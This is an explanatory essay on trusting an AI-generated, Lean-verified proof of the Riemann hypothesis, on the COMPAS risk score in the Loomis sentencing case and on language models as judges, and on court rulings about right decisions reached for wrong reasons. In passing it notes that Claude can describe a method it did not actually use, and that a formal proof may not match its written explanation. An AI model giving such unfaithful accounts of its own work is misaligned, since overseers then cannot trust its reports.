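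The checkers didn't have to trust Claude either. Claude may have made many mistakes while looking for the proof, and some models do reach right answers through faulty steps, but Lean's kernel would have rejected a final proof that contained a faulty step. People can check the Lean code, which doesn't record how Claude thought, without knowing how the proof was found, just as they can check a claimed pair of factors by multiplying them.

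Familiar reasoning can be riskier to accept than unfamiliar reasoning. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, in the usual style of a mathematics paper. Torres (2026) records in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that about eight hours later Vakil added a note that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Those objections may be wrong, or the problems may be easy to fix. But even an expert who can follow every page of such a draft has less reason to believe its conclusion than to believe the one that Lean has checked.

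People still have to trust the axioms, the definitions and the checkers. Nearly all mathematicians accept the three standard axioms. One says that two statements are equal if each implies the other. Another, a form of the axiom of choice, allows picking an element from any non-empty collection. The third allows treating equivalent objects as the same object. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so checking cannot remove the need to trust the axioms, either in a computer-checked proof or in one on paper.

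Someone has to read the definitions. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge also proved a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions and wrote new formal statements for it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these clause by clause. In two of the clauses, the statement is true only because of a strict inequality, a "less than" that someone could easily have typed as "less than or equal to". With the wrong sign, the statement would also cover genuine zeros that lie elsewhere, and would be false. The statement is correct, but only a person who knows what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis could confirm that.

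The checkers could all share a flaw, though this is very unlikely when separate teams wrote them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who ran many of the checks, put the chance of anything being wrong at approximately zero.

The checks also cover only the Lean code, not any explanation that people attach to it. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids, did not correspond to the written proof. A Lean proof can therefore be correct while the written argument that accompanies it is wrong, much as Claude can add two numbers correctly and then describe a method it did not use.

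### The demand for understanding

Many mathematicians accept all this and are still unhappy. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians must be able to grasp a proof's ideas and pass them on. A reader can, at least in principle, work through such a proof alone, and so has a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on anyone's word. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted the proof is relying on something closer to testimony.

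The comparison with testimony is only partly fair, because anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the checks instead of taking Anthropic's word for the result. De Toffoli and Duede also describe the standard explanation of why ordinary proofs establish their theorems despite gaps and small mistakes, which is that mathematicians could in principle formalize them. If that is right, Alpöge's proof already has what makes other proofs reliable. It lacks the ideas that people hope to learn from a proof, so the objection is much stronger as a complaint about the proof's value than as a reason to doubt the theorem.

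In 1994, the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians' success should be measured by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics. By that measure, the 17 million unread lines had achieved almost nothing on the day they came out.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is more hostile. The association, which formed in September to protect human mathematicians from the threats of AI, wrote the statement on the day of the release. It claimed that nobody can be certain the proof is correct, but that claim was out of date within a day, when the proof was certified. More checking would not answer the association's other complaints. It says that no human understands the proof well enough to take responsibility for it, and that the companies that can produce such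 proofs are gaining power over research. It also says that the hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of whole areas of mathematics, and that the new proof fails to do this.

### Five stages of solving a problem

Three months before the release, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warned that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, asks in the essay what solving a problem is supposed to achieve. He starts with the simplest goal, solving as many problems as possible, and adds to it each time he finds something missing. He ends with five stages:

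1. Someone produces a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand.
4. The community digests it, accepts it and uses its ideas in further work.
5. The result enters the standard theory of the subject, with the best proof and not just the first one, and teachers pass it on to students.

Mathematicians used to treat the first stage as a proxy for the later ones, because someone who solved a hard problem nearly always developed new techniques and trained other people in them. AI can complete the first stage without the later ones. Tao expects there to be more proofs than people can verify, and more verified proofs than they can explain. He thinks the last stage is the slowest and the most valuable, partly because many applications have to wait for it. AI models learned their mathematics from theories that people had organized over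 centuries.

Tao also doubts that better writing by AI would be enough. People writing up a proof often leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which help readers see where to slow down. An AI model may edit out these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how "digested" they were, and puts Alpöge's proof last. The first result on the list had a human-readable proof as well as a Lean version. By Tao's account, Alpöge's proof went through the first two stages in a day and had barely begun the third.

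Another risk is that the later stages never happen. Tao (2026) wrote about the Navier–Stokes problem in September, shortly before OpenAI solved it. He hoped that people would solve it with AI's help and open up new lines of research along the way, and feared that a mainly AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Once the answer is known, fewer people may want to spend years developing the ideas that a human solution would have needed.

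### Accepting the proof now and explaining it later

The mathematician Brian Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge didn't fully understand. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a number theorist's blog, asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the bin instead. It argues that Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, which is no longer the case. Persiflage borrows the mathematician Daniel Litt's comparison of AI mathematics to a library of every possible book. In Persiflage's version, Alpöge has taken a book containing a proof off the shelf, so everyone can now try to read it and the work on RH can begin.

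A commenter under the post notes that nobody understands the full proof of the classification of finite simple groups either. Mathematicians accept that result, a complete list of the building blocks of symmetry, though its proof spans hundreds of papers written over several decades. The parallel is helpful but incomplete, because each of those papers had an author who understood it and could answer questions about it, and nobody could do that for parts of Alpöge's proof when he released it.

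This reply is a good defense of releasing the proof, since secrecy would not have helped anyone understand it, and the people who want to explain it need access to it. It is less convincing as a general plan for mathematics. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Max Weinreich (2026) doubts that people can get the same understanding by digesting AI-written proofs, because mathematicians come to understand an argument largely by working it out and writing it up themselves. Weinreich, whose essay led to the Association for Human Mathematics, illustrates this with an old chess trick. A novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to get either a win and a loss or two draws, but has only relayed the grandmasters' moves.

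### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar dispute in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of them. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that such a map must contain at least one. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that the map could be replaced by a smaller one, and that any four-colouring of the smaller map would give a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map must have a four-colouring, because the original was supposed to be the smallest map without one. The original therefore has one too, which contradicts the assumption that it needs a fifth colour.

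Anyone could rerun the program, but there were too many cases for a person to realistically read through. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recalls that the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought the proof challenged common assumptions about how proofs give people knowledge, and wasn't just unusually long. Mathematicians had expected to be able to survey a proof, but now they believed a theorem partly because of the result of running a program, as a physicist believes the result of an experiment.

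Formal verification has since addressed part of this worry. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust a program written for that one proof. By 2005, Georges Gonthier had rewritten the argument for a proof assistant, whose small kernel checks proofs of every kind and has been tested on many of them. But his version gave no shorter explanation of why four colours are enough. Enayat writes that a proof can certify a conclusion without making clear why it holds, and cites the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who argued in 1999 that proofs matter mainly for the methods and connections they contain.

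The Riemann proof is in one respect harder to accept than the four-colour proof was, because its strategy came largely from the machine. Appel and Haken understood their strategy and used the computer to work through the cases, so a student could learn the idea in an afternoon. But the Riemann proof links 12 fields of mathematics, so it probably contains ideas that people would find useful, whereas a list of a thousand cases may have no deeper explanation.

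### An AI proof that experts unpacked

Number theorists had already understood a related AI proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". Mathematicians had long known that every zero of the zeta function has a real part below 1, but they could not rule out zeros with real parts closer and closer to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that the real parts never exceed some fixed number below 1, which the full hypothesis lowers to 1/2.

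Less than two weeks after the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had worked through the proof. They had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one used hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the vast majority of the consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

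This shows that an AI proof can be strange at first and still teach people something within weeks. The case was favourable, though, because the proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered, so some of the people best prepared to read it were available at once. The later proof spans 12 fields by Zador's count, and nobody is an expert in all of them. But it seems to need no new kind of mathematics, which makes it more likely that specialists can each explain a part.

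### Progress in explaining the new proof

Volunteers first tried to find out what the 17 million lines contained. In the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, Jay (2026) says that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of which are established theories that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Much of the proof is therefore mathematics that some specialist already knows, written out at great length. The volunteers then tried to delete everything the final theorem didn't use, but this removed at most about 8 per cent of the code, and they never got the trimmed version to compile.

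On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite of the proof in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and the readable one has about 300,000, with notes and a guide for human readers. An ordinary computer can build the new version in one to two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems and that six checkers accepted it on 26 November, including the slow ones that were still checking the original a few days earlier.

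Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. But he got that number by scaling down a figure of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge had called a joke. Scaling down 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Neither result is reliable, because the compact code probably packs more into each line, but both are about the length of a long research paper or a book.

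A formal checker makes such drastic rewriting safer because it catches any change that breaks the argument. Slides from Lean (2026) describe an earlier example. Johan Commelin led a team that checked a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, who still had some doubts about it. The team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze said Lean had helped people find their way through the "thick jungle" of the argument.

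Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, is trying to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory. His draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and covers only the original hypothesis. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and then reduces that inequality to 13 numbered assumptions. The draft proves none of the 13 outright, so readers must still rely on the Lean code to be sure of them. Rubinstein wrote the draft with Claude and two other AI systems, which is the kind of second-hand digestion that worries Weinreich. However, readers can now see how the main parts of the proof fit together and which 13 assumptions still need an explanation.

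Other mathematicians are evidently keen to learn. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

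## A prison sentence informed by a secret risk score

Mathematicians can take years to work out why a checked proof works, but a judge has to choose a sentence at the hearing, and nothing can check that sentence afterwards as Lean checks a proof. A judge in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, sent Eric Loomis to prison after reading, among other things, a computer program's estimate of how likely he was to commit more crimes. The company that made the program would not reveal how it calculated the estimate.

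### The charges and the score

According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and they charged him with five crimes as a repeat offender. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which allows a judge to consider them when sentencing the defendant for the crimes he has admitted.

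The judge's background report on Loomis came with an assessment from COMPAS, a program Northpointe had designed to help prison and probation staff plan supervision and treatment. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on such tools, explains that COMPAS uses the answers to 137 questions, such as how many of a defendant's friends use illegal drugs. It produces scores from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 8 or more "high". COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, which cover offences before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

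The background report warned that these scores should not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited them as factors in the sentence anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history under supervision and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible 17 and a half years. When Loomis later asked for a new sentencing hearing, the judge said he would have received exactly the same sentence without COMPAS.

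### Three complaints about due process

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Defendants in Wisconsin have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but he could not check a formula that Northpointe treated as a trade secret. The court replied that he had seen the same document as the judge and could have corrected the facts in it. The document listed 21 questions and his answers, one of which was that he had 12 previous arrests.

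That reply addresses only the formula's inputs. If the true number of arrests had been two, Loomis could have proved the mistake but could not have shown how much correcting it should lower his score. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that courts did not know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

Loomis also complained that the score described a group rather than him. Wisconsin's own corrections department says that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court accepted that a sentence determined by such a score might be unlawful, but it thought that a score considered alongside other evidence could give the judge a fuller picture of the individual.

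His last complaint was that COMPAS considered his sex. Because its method was secret, the two sides could not agree on how. Loomis believed that being male counted as a risk factor, while the state said that COMPAS only compared men with other men. The court held that using sex made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women. It also held that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him. But someone who thinks that a court must not punish people for their sex can accept the statistics and still object. Loomis cited a 1976 decision in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, despite the state's figures on young men's drinking. That decision rested on the right to equal protection, which Loomis had not invoked.

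### The ruling and its warnings

All seven justices upheld the sentence, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) records. Judges may consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may it be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. A judge who considers a score must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court required future background reports to carry these limits and five warnings:

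- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs its factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a check on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
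- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, and admitted that the court did not understand COMPAS. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it over Abrahamson's dissent.

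Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect due process. Oddly, the ruling makes the score safest to use when it makes no difference. If the other factors already support the sentence, the judge hardly needs COMPAS, but if the score tips a close case, the judge seems to be relying on it. The judge in Loomis's case said the score reinforced the other evidence. But the scores are based largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered, so some of that reinforcement came from counting the same facts twice.

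### How often the score is right

Nobody can check whether Loomis would have reoffended on probation, because he went to prison. Researchers can only test COMPAS on people whose later arrests they know about. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online who had little or no experience of criminal justice. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. They correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. A formula that used only two facts about each defendant was about as accurate as COMPAS, which used 137.

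Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that telling participants after each guess whether they were right had made the original experiment easier. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, they repeated it with and without this feedback, and added a test on violent crime, for which far fewer people are rearrested. The last row of the table is calculated from the share of defendants whom police did not rearrest.

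| Who or what predicts | Any rearrest | Rearrest for violence |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Simple statistical formula | 68% | 89% |
| Always predicting no rearrest | 52% | 89% |

COMPAS was wrong about roughly one defendant in three. Predicting that nobody would be violent would match its 89 per cent accuracy for violent crime. It may still be useful for ranking people by risk, which Lin and colleagues found it did better than participants without feedback. In all these figures, an arrest counts as proof of a crime, although police miss many offenders and arrest some innocent people.

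The errors differed by race. *Algorithmic fairness*, a paper on regulation, summarises an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of over 10,000 people arrested in Broward County. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a misleadingly high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were almost twice as likely as Black defendants to get a misleadingly low one. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant about the same risk regardless of race. Both claims can be true at once, as an invented example shows.

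| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 60 people, 36 reoffend | 20 people, 12 reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 40 people, 12 reoffend | 80 people, 24 reoffend |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 24 of 52 (46%) | 8 of 64 (12.5%) |

A high rating means a 60 per cent risk in both groups, and a low one means 30 per cent. But a person in group A who will not reoffend is almost four times as likely to get a high rating as such a person in the other group, because more people in group A reoffend and so more are rated high. Whether the score is fair depends on which comparison matters more, and greater accuracy alone does not settle that.

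### The gatecrasher

Suppose a program that could predict perfectly showed that a shoplifter would steal once a month for the next 20 years. Locking the shoplifter up for 20 years would prevent all those thefts, but few people would think it a just sentence for a single theft. As the Supreme Court of Wisconsin notes, sentencing is also meant to punish people for what they have done and to deter others, and a forecast of one person's behaviour has little bearing on either.

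Accurate statistics can seem inadequate even when a court only has to decide what happened. *The Probable and the Provable* (Cohen, 1977) imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who climbed the fence. They sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that this spectator did not pay is 0.501, and a civil claim normally needs only to be more likely true than false. By that standard, the organisers should win. They should also win against everyone else in the stands, and so collect 1,000 admission fees when 499 people have already paid.

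Finding all 1,000 liable would be absurd, but a court that did so would be wrong 499 times, while one that let them all off would be wrong 501 times. Convicting a spectator on the numbers alone still seems wrong when the probability of guilt is much higher, as in Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), where only ten of the 1,000 have paid. Yet courts readily act on the word of an eyewitness who is right about 70 per cent of the time.

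Enoch and colleagues trace the difference to what philosophers call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. If the spectator had paid, a reasonably reliable witness would probably not have reported seeing anyone climb the fence, so the court would not have found against the spectator. But the attendance figures would have been practically the same, so a verdict based on them would have been the same too.

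They think courts should value sensitivity for its effect on behaviour. Valuing it for its own sake is what they call "knowledge fetishism". If a court convicts on attendance figures, a man outside the stadium who knows that nearly everyone is climbing the fence also knows that the court will convict him whether or not he pays, so the law gives him no reason to pay. The risk of testimony does give him a reason, because a witness might see him climb.

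Blome-Tillmann answers with a story in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*. Sarah is walking to the pub to watch a match when she sees crowds climbing into the stadium and joins them. The only evidence against her is a photograph of her inside and the fact that 70 per cent of those present had not paid. If she had not climbed in, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. The verdict against her is therefore sensitive, but the evidence seems as weak as it was against the other spectators. The appeal to incentives handles this case somewhat better, since the threat of such a verdict gives Sarah a reason to stay away but none to pay if she goes in. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) maintain that a clarified version of their account can handle the counterexamples.

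Loomis's score has a similar weakness. If he had been about to give up crime for good, his record would have been the same and his score nearly the same. A judge who predicts from the record without a computer has this problem too. The incentive argument favors COMPAS more, because a score that rises with each arrest gives people a reason to avoid the next one. They have no such reason if the increase comes from their parents having gone to prison. The COMPAS questionnaire covers this, but the secrecy prevents anyone outside the company from finding out whether the answer raises the score.

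### Results, procedure or reasons

Philosophers disagree about what would give Loomis a reason to accept the sentence even if he thought it wrong. On an instrumental account, a way of making decisions is legitimate if it produces better results than the alternatives. A supporter would ask whether judges who see COMPAS scores prevent more crime, or imprison fewer people needlessly, than judges who do not. Nobody knew the answer for Wisconsin, because no check of the scores had been completed there. The later tests suggest that a published formula with a few inputs would do about as well, so an instrumentalist might well support using risk scores but replace COMPAS with a simpler formula.

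Others hold that a decision gets its legitimacy from a fair procedure, such as a hearing before an impartial judge, a chance to answer the evidence and a right of appeal. Loomis had all of these in some form. But he lacked full contestability, the ability to challenge a decision effectively and have it changed, because he could dispute the facts about his record but not the weight COMPAS gave them. Publishing the formula would largely satisfy this account, even if the scores became no more accurate.

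A third account, public reason, is associated with the philosopher John Rawls and requires the state to justify its power by reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. John Danaher applies a related idea to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. He starts from David Estlund's argument that people may reasonably refuse to be governed by experts, even if the experts do know better. Algorithms raise the same problem when they take public decisions out of the reach of human understanding and participation. Danaher is pessimistic about the remedies. Keeping algorithms out of government would mean giving up their benefits, and if they stay, people may not be able to keep up with them.

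Loomis could hardly deny that repeated failures under supervision are a relevant reason to refuse probation, even if he thought the judge gave them too much weight. A high risk score, shown as a bar on a chart, gives him no comparable reason to accept or dispute. Publishing the formula might not be enough either, since a man could accept a longer sentence because of his record but reasonably refuse one because he is male.

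Afrouzi takes the demand for reasons further in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. Afrouzi argues that even if an AI system accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, its output would come from correlations in legal texts and not from the kind of rationale that makes a judicial decision valid. This argument would rule out AI judges however good they became. It also sets a high standard for human judges, who may write down a sound rationale for a decision they reached in some other way.

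### The best case for judging by results

Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose which of two criminal court systems their children will live under. The first convicts only on evidence that gives knowledge of guilt. The second uses less respectable evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. A court's good reasoning is little comfort to someone wrongly imprisoned, and Enoch and colleagues think it would be perverse to choose the first system.

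Human decisions are also a poor standard. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin observes that judges often rely on intuition, and officers on their usual practice, to decide questions such as how long supervision should last. Courts trust eyewitnesses over statistics even though eyewitnesses are often mistaken, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* reports that a few writers regard this preference as mere bias.

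The most favourable figures for risk scores come from another tool, the LSI-R, which Lin and colleagues tested on offenders in a south-western state. Suppose the state can supervise only half of its offenders and wants to choose the riskiest. The half chosen by the LSI-R contained 74 per cent of those who later returned to prison, compared with 58 per cent for the half chosen by the study's participants, who had detailed descriptions but no feedback. The participants were members of the public, so experienced judges might do better. But judges seldom learn how their predictions turned out, and the participants did worst without feedback.

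*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from several language models with those of judges, using the judges' average as a rough standard because nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. For example, if five judges give the same offender two, three, four, five and six years, their sentences are on average 1.2 years from the four-year mean, while a model that always gives four and a half years is only half a year from it. An offender would have good reason to prefer the model, since the sentence would not depend on which judge was free that day. But if all five judges are too harsh, the model will be consistently too harsh as well.

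The choice between the two court systems is easy because everyone agrees that convicting an innocent person is a mistake. People disagree, however, about which prison sentences are mistakes. The instrumental argument is therefore much stronger for using a tested score to choose whom to supervise than for letting a program set the length of a prison sentence.

### Language models as judges

Risk scores address a single question, but language models can decide a whole case and write the opinion. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Of these two factors, only precedent was legally relevant.

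Sympathy swayed the judges but not GPT-4o, whose decisions depended strongly on precedent. In the original study, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn found no detectable effect of precedent on the judges' decisions. The judges' written reasons nevertheless discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics. By the standard people apply to AI systems, these were not faithful explanations.

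The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner described a second experiment. It concerned choice of law, the question of which state's law applies when a case involves more than one state. For example, two people from one state might crash their cars in another that limits damages. Some states settle this with a fixed rule and others with a looser standard. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The AI models made no mistakes in applying the governing law.

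People disagree about whether this means the models reasoned better. A *Washington Post* column, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the first experiment shows either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom". Posner leans towards the judges. He pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and that few people would want a student as their judge. He thinks models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of the experience and social judgement behind real decisions. Posner and Saran conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them.

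The experiments cannot settle this, because their designers decided in advance what counted as irrelevant. They show that the models followed the law more closely, but not that this led to better decisions. Still, anyone who calls the judges' sympathy wisdom has to explain why they left it out of their opinions, where the losing side could have answered it. Whether sympathy is appropriate also depends on the kind of case. It has no official place in an appeal on a point of law, but a Wisconsin judge is supposed to consider the offender's character at sentencing, so a model that ignored everything personal about Loomis would have been breaking the rules.

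The models may also be less consistent than these results suggest. *LLMs in Court*, which tested GPT-4 and other older models on standard legal tasks, found that small changes in the wording of a request could change their legal conclusions. A model that treats a likeable defendant and an unlikeable one the same might still reach different conclusions if two clerks worded the question differently.

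Posner cited surveys in which most federal judges reported using AI tools in some way. He also cited an appeals judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. That judge disclosed using the model, but Posner expects others to use AI without always saying so. Loomis at least knew that there was a score and could challenge it all the way to the state's highest court.

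## Court rulings on sound decisions made for bad reasons

The judge who sent Eric Loomis to prison said that the sentence would have been the same without the risk score. Officials and lower courts often make a similar defence when someone finds a fault in their reasoning, arguing that the decision was right even if the reason for it was bad. Appeal judges accept this defence in some cases and reject it in others, and they worked out when to do each decades before courts encountered risk-scoring software.

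### A wrong reason for the right tax bill

In July 1929, a Wisconsin manufacturer paid a shareholder named Gowran a dividend of about 533 preferred shares. The company bought them back three months later for $53,371.50. The US tax commissioner sent Gowran an extra tax bill, citing the buyback. The Board of Tax Appeals eventually upheld the bill for a different reason, that the dividend itself was taxable.

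In *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Board of Tax Appeals' reason for taxing Gowran, because Congress had exempted dividends paid in shares. But Gowran had paid nothing for the shares, so all the money he got for them was taxable profit. The Court upheld the tax bill on this ground, following a settled rule that an appeal court must uphold a correct judgment even if the lower court gave a wrong reason for it. Because nobody had raised this argument before the Board, the Court let Gowran ask for a chance to prove further facts.

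### The SEC's order

Six years later, in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to uphold a government agency's decision in this way. The agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), regulates trading in company shares. A company that owned water, gas and electricity suppliers needed the SEC's approval to reorganise. While the SEC was considering its plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan, these would have become shares in the new company with a book value of about $1.16 million.

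The SEC accepted that the managers had paid a fair price and hidden nothing, but it ordered them to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest. Other owners could exchange their shares for shares in the new company. The SEC said it was applying principles courts had already set for people in positions of trust. This was a mistake, because courts had never forbidden managers to buy their own company's shares merely because they were managers.

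The SEC's lawyers gave the Supreme Court a better reason for the order. They argued that managers largely control the timing and terms of a reorganisation, and that the agency had seen enough reorganisations to justify a strict rule. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, agreed that the SEC had broad powers to protect investors. But the agency had not relied on those powers or on its experience when it made the order. The Court could judge the order only on the grounds the SEC had given at the time, and those grounds did not support it.

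### Who has the right to choose

Frankfurter did not overturn the rule in Gowran's case. It would be wasteful, he wrote, to send a case back so that a lower court could repeat a decision the appeal court already knew to be right. Gowran's tax depended on the law and on agreed facts, and the justices could apply the law as well as the Board could. But whether managers should profit from buying shares during a reorganisation was a policy question that Congress had given to the SEC. If the justices had upheld the order for the lawyers' reason, they would have made that policy themselves. Frankfurter compared this to a case that depends on a fact only a jury may decide. If no jury has decided it, an appeal court cannot do so instead.

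Agencies, like courts, can sometimes have a decision upheld despite wrong reasons, since the Court said that the tax commissioner's bill could stand even if his were wrong. His case differed from the SEC's because tax law gave one right answer, which judges could work out for themselves, while the SEC had to choose between several answers that the law allowed.

After the ruling, the SEC reconsidered the case and reached the same result. This time, it relied on its own reasoning that managers who buy shares during a reorganisation have a conflict of interest even if they act in good faith. In 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order.

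Justice Hugo Black complained in 1943 that the Court was only making the SEC "use more words". In 1947, Justice Robert Jackson dissented because he thought the SEC's new explanation should not have been enough to uphold its order. He wrote that the order, the evidence and the law were all the same as before, so review by the courts had become a "hopeless formality". He also mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience of a problem the agency had never faced. Frankfurter joined his dissent.

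Jackson had a point, since the managers had won in 1943 and still lost their profit. But after the second order, other companies could read the SEC's reasoning about such purchases, and critics could challenge it. An agency that has to reconsider may also change its decision, although the SEC did not.

### A reasonable choice with a contrived reason

The SEC based its first order on a bad reason that it apparently believed. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a respectable reason that an official had apparently not acted on.

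In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. His own statisticians advised against the question. They predicted it would cut the response rate of households with non-citizens by 5.1 per cent, and preferred to use existing government records. Ross replied that those records were missing for about a tenth of the population. Without the question, the statisticians would have to estimate the citizenship of 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if the census asked.

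Five justices held that this was a reasonable choice and that the law left it to Ross, not the statisticians. But a different group of five held that the reason he gave was contrived. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the opinion, was the only justice in both groups.

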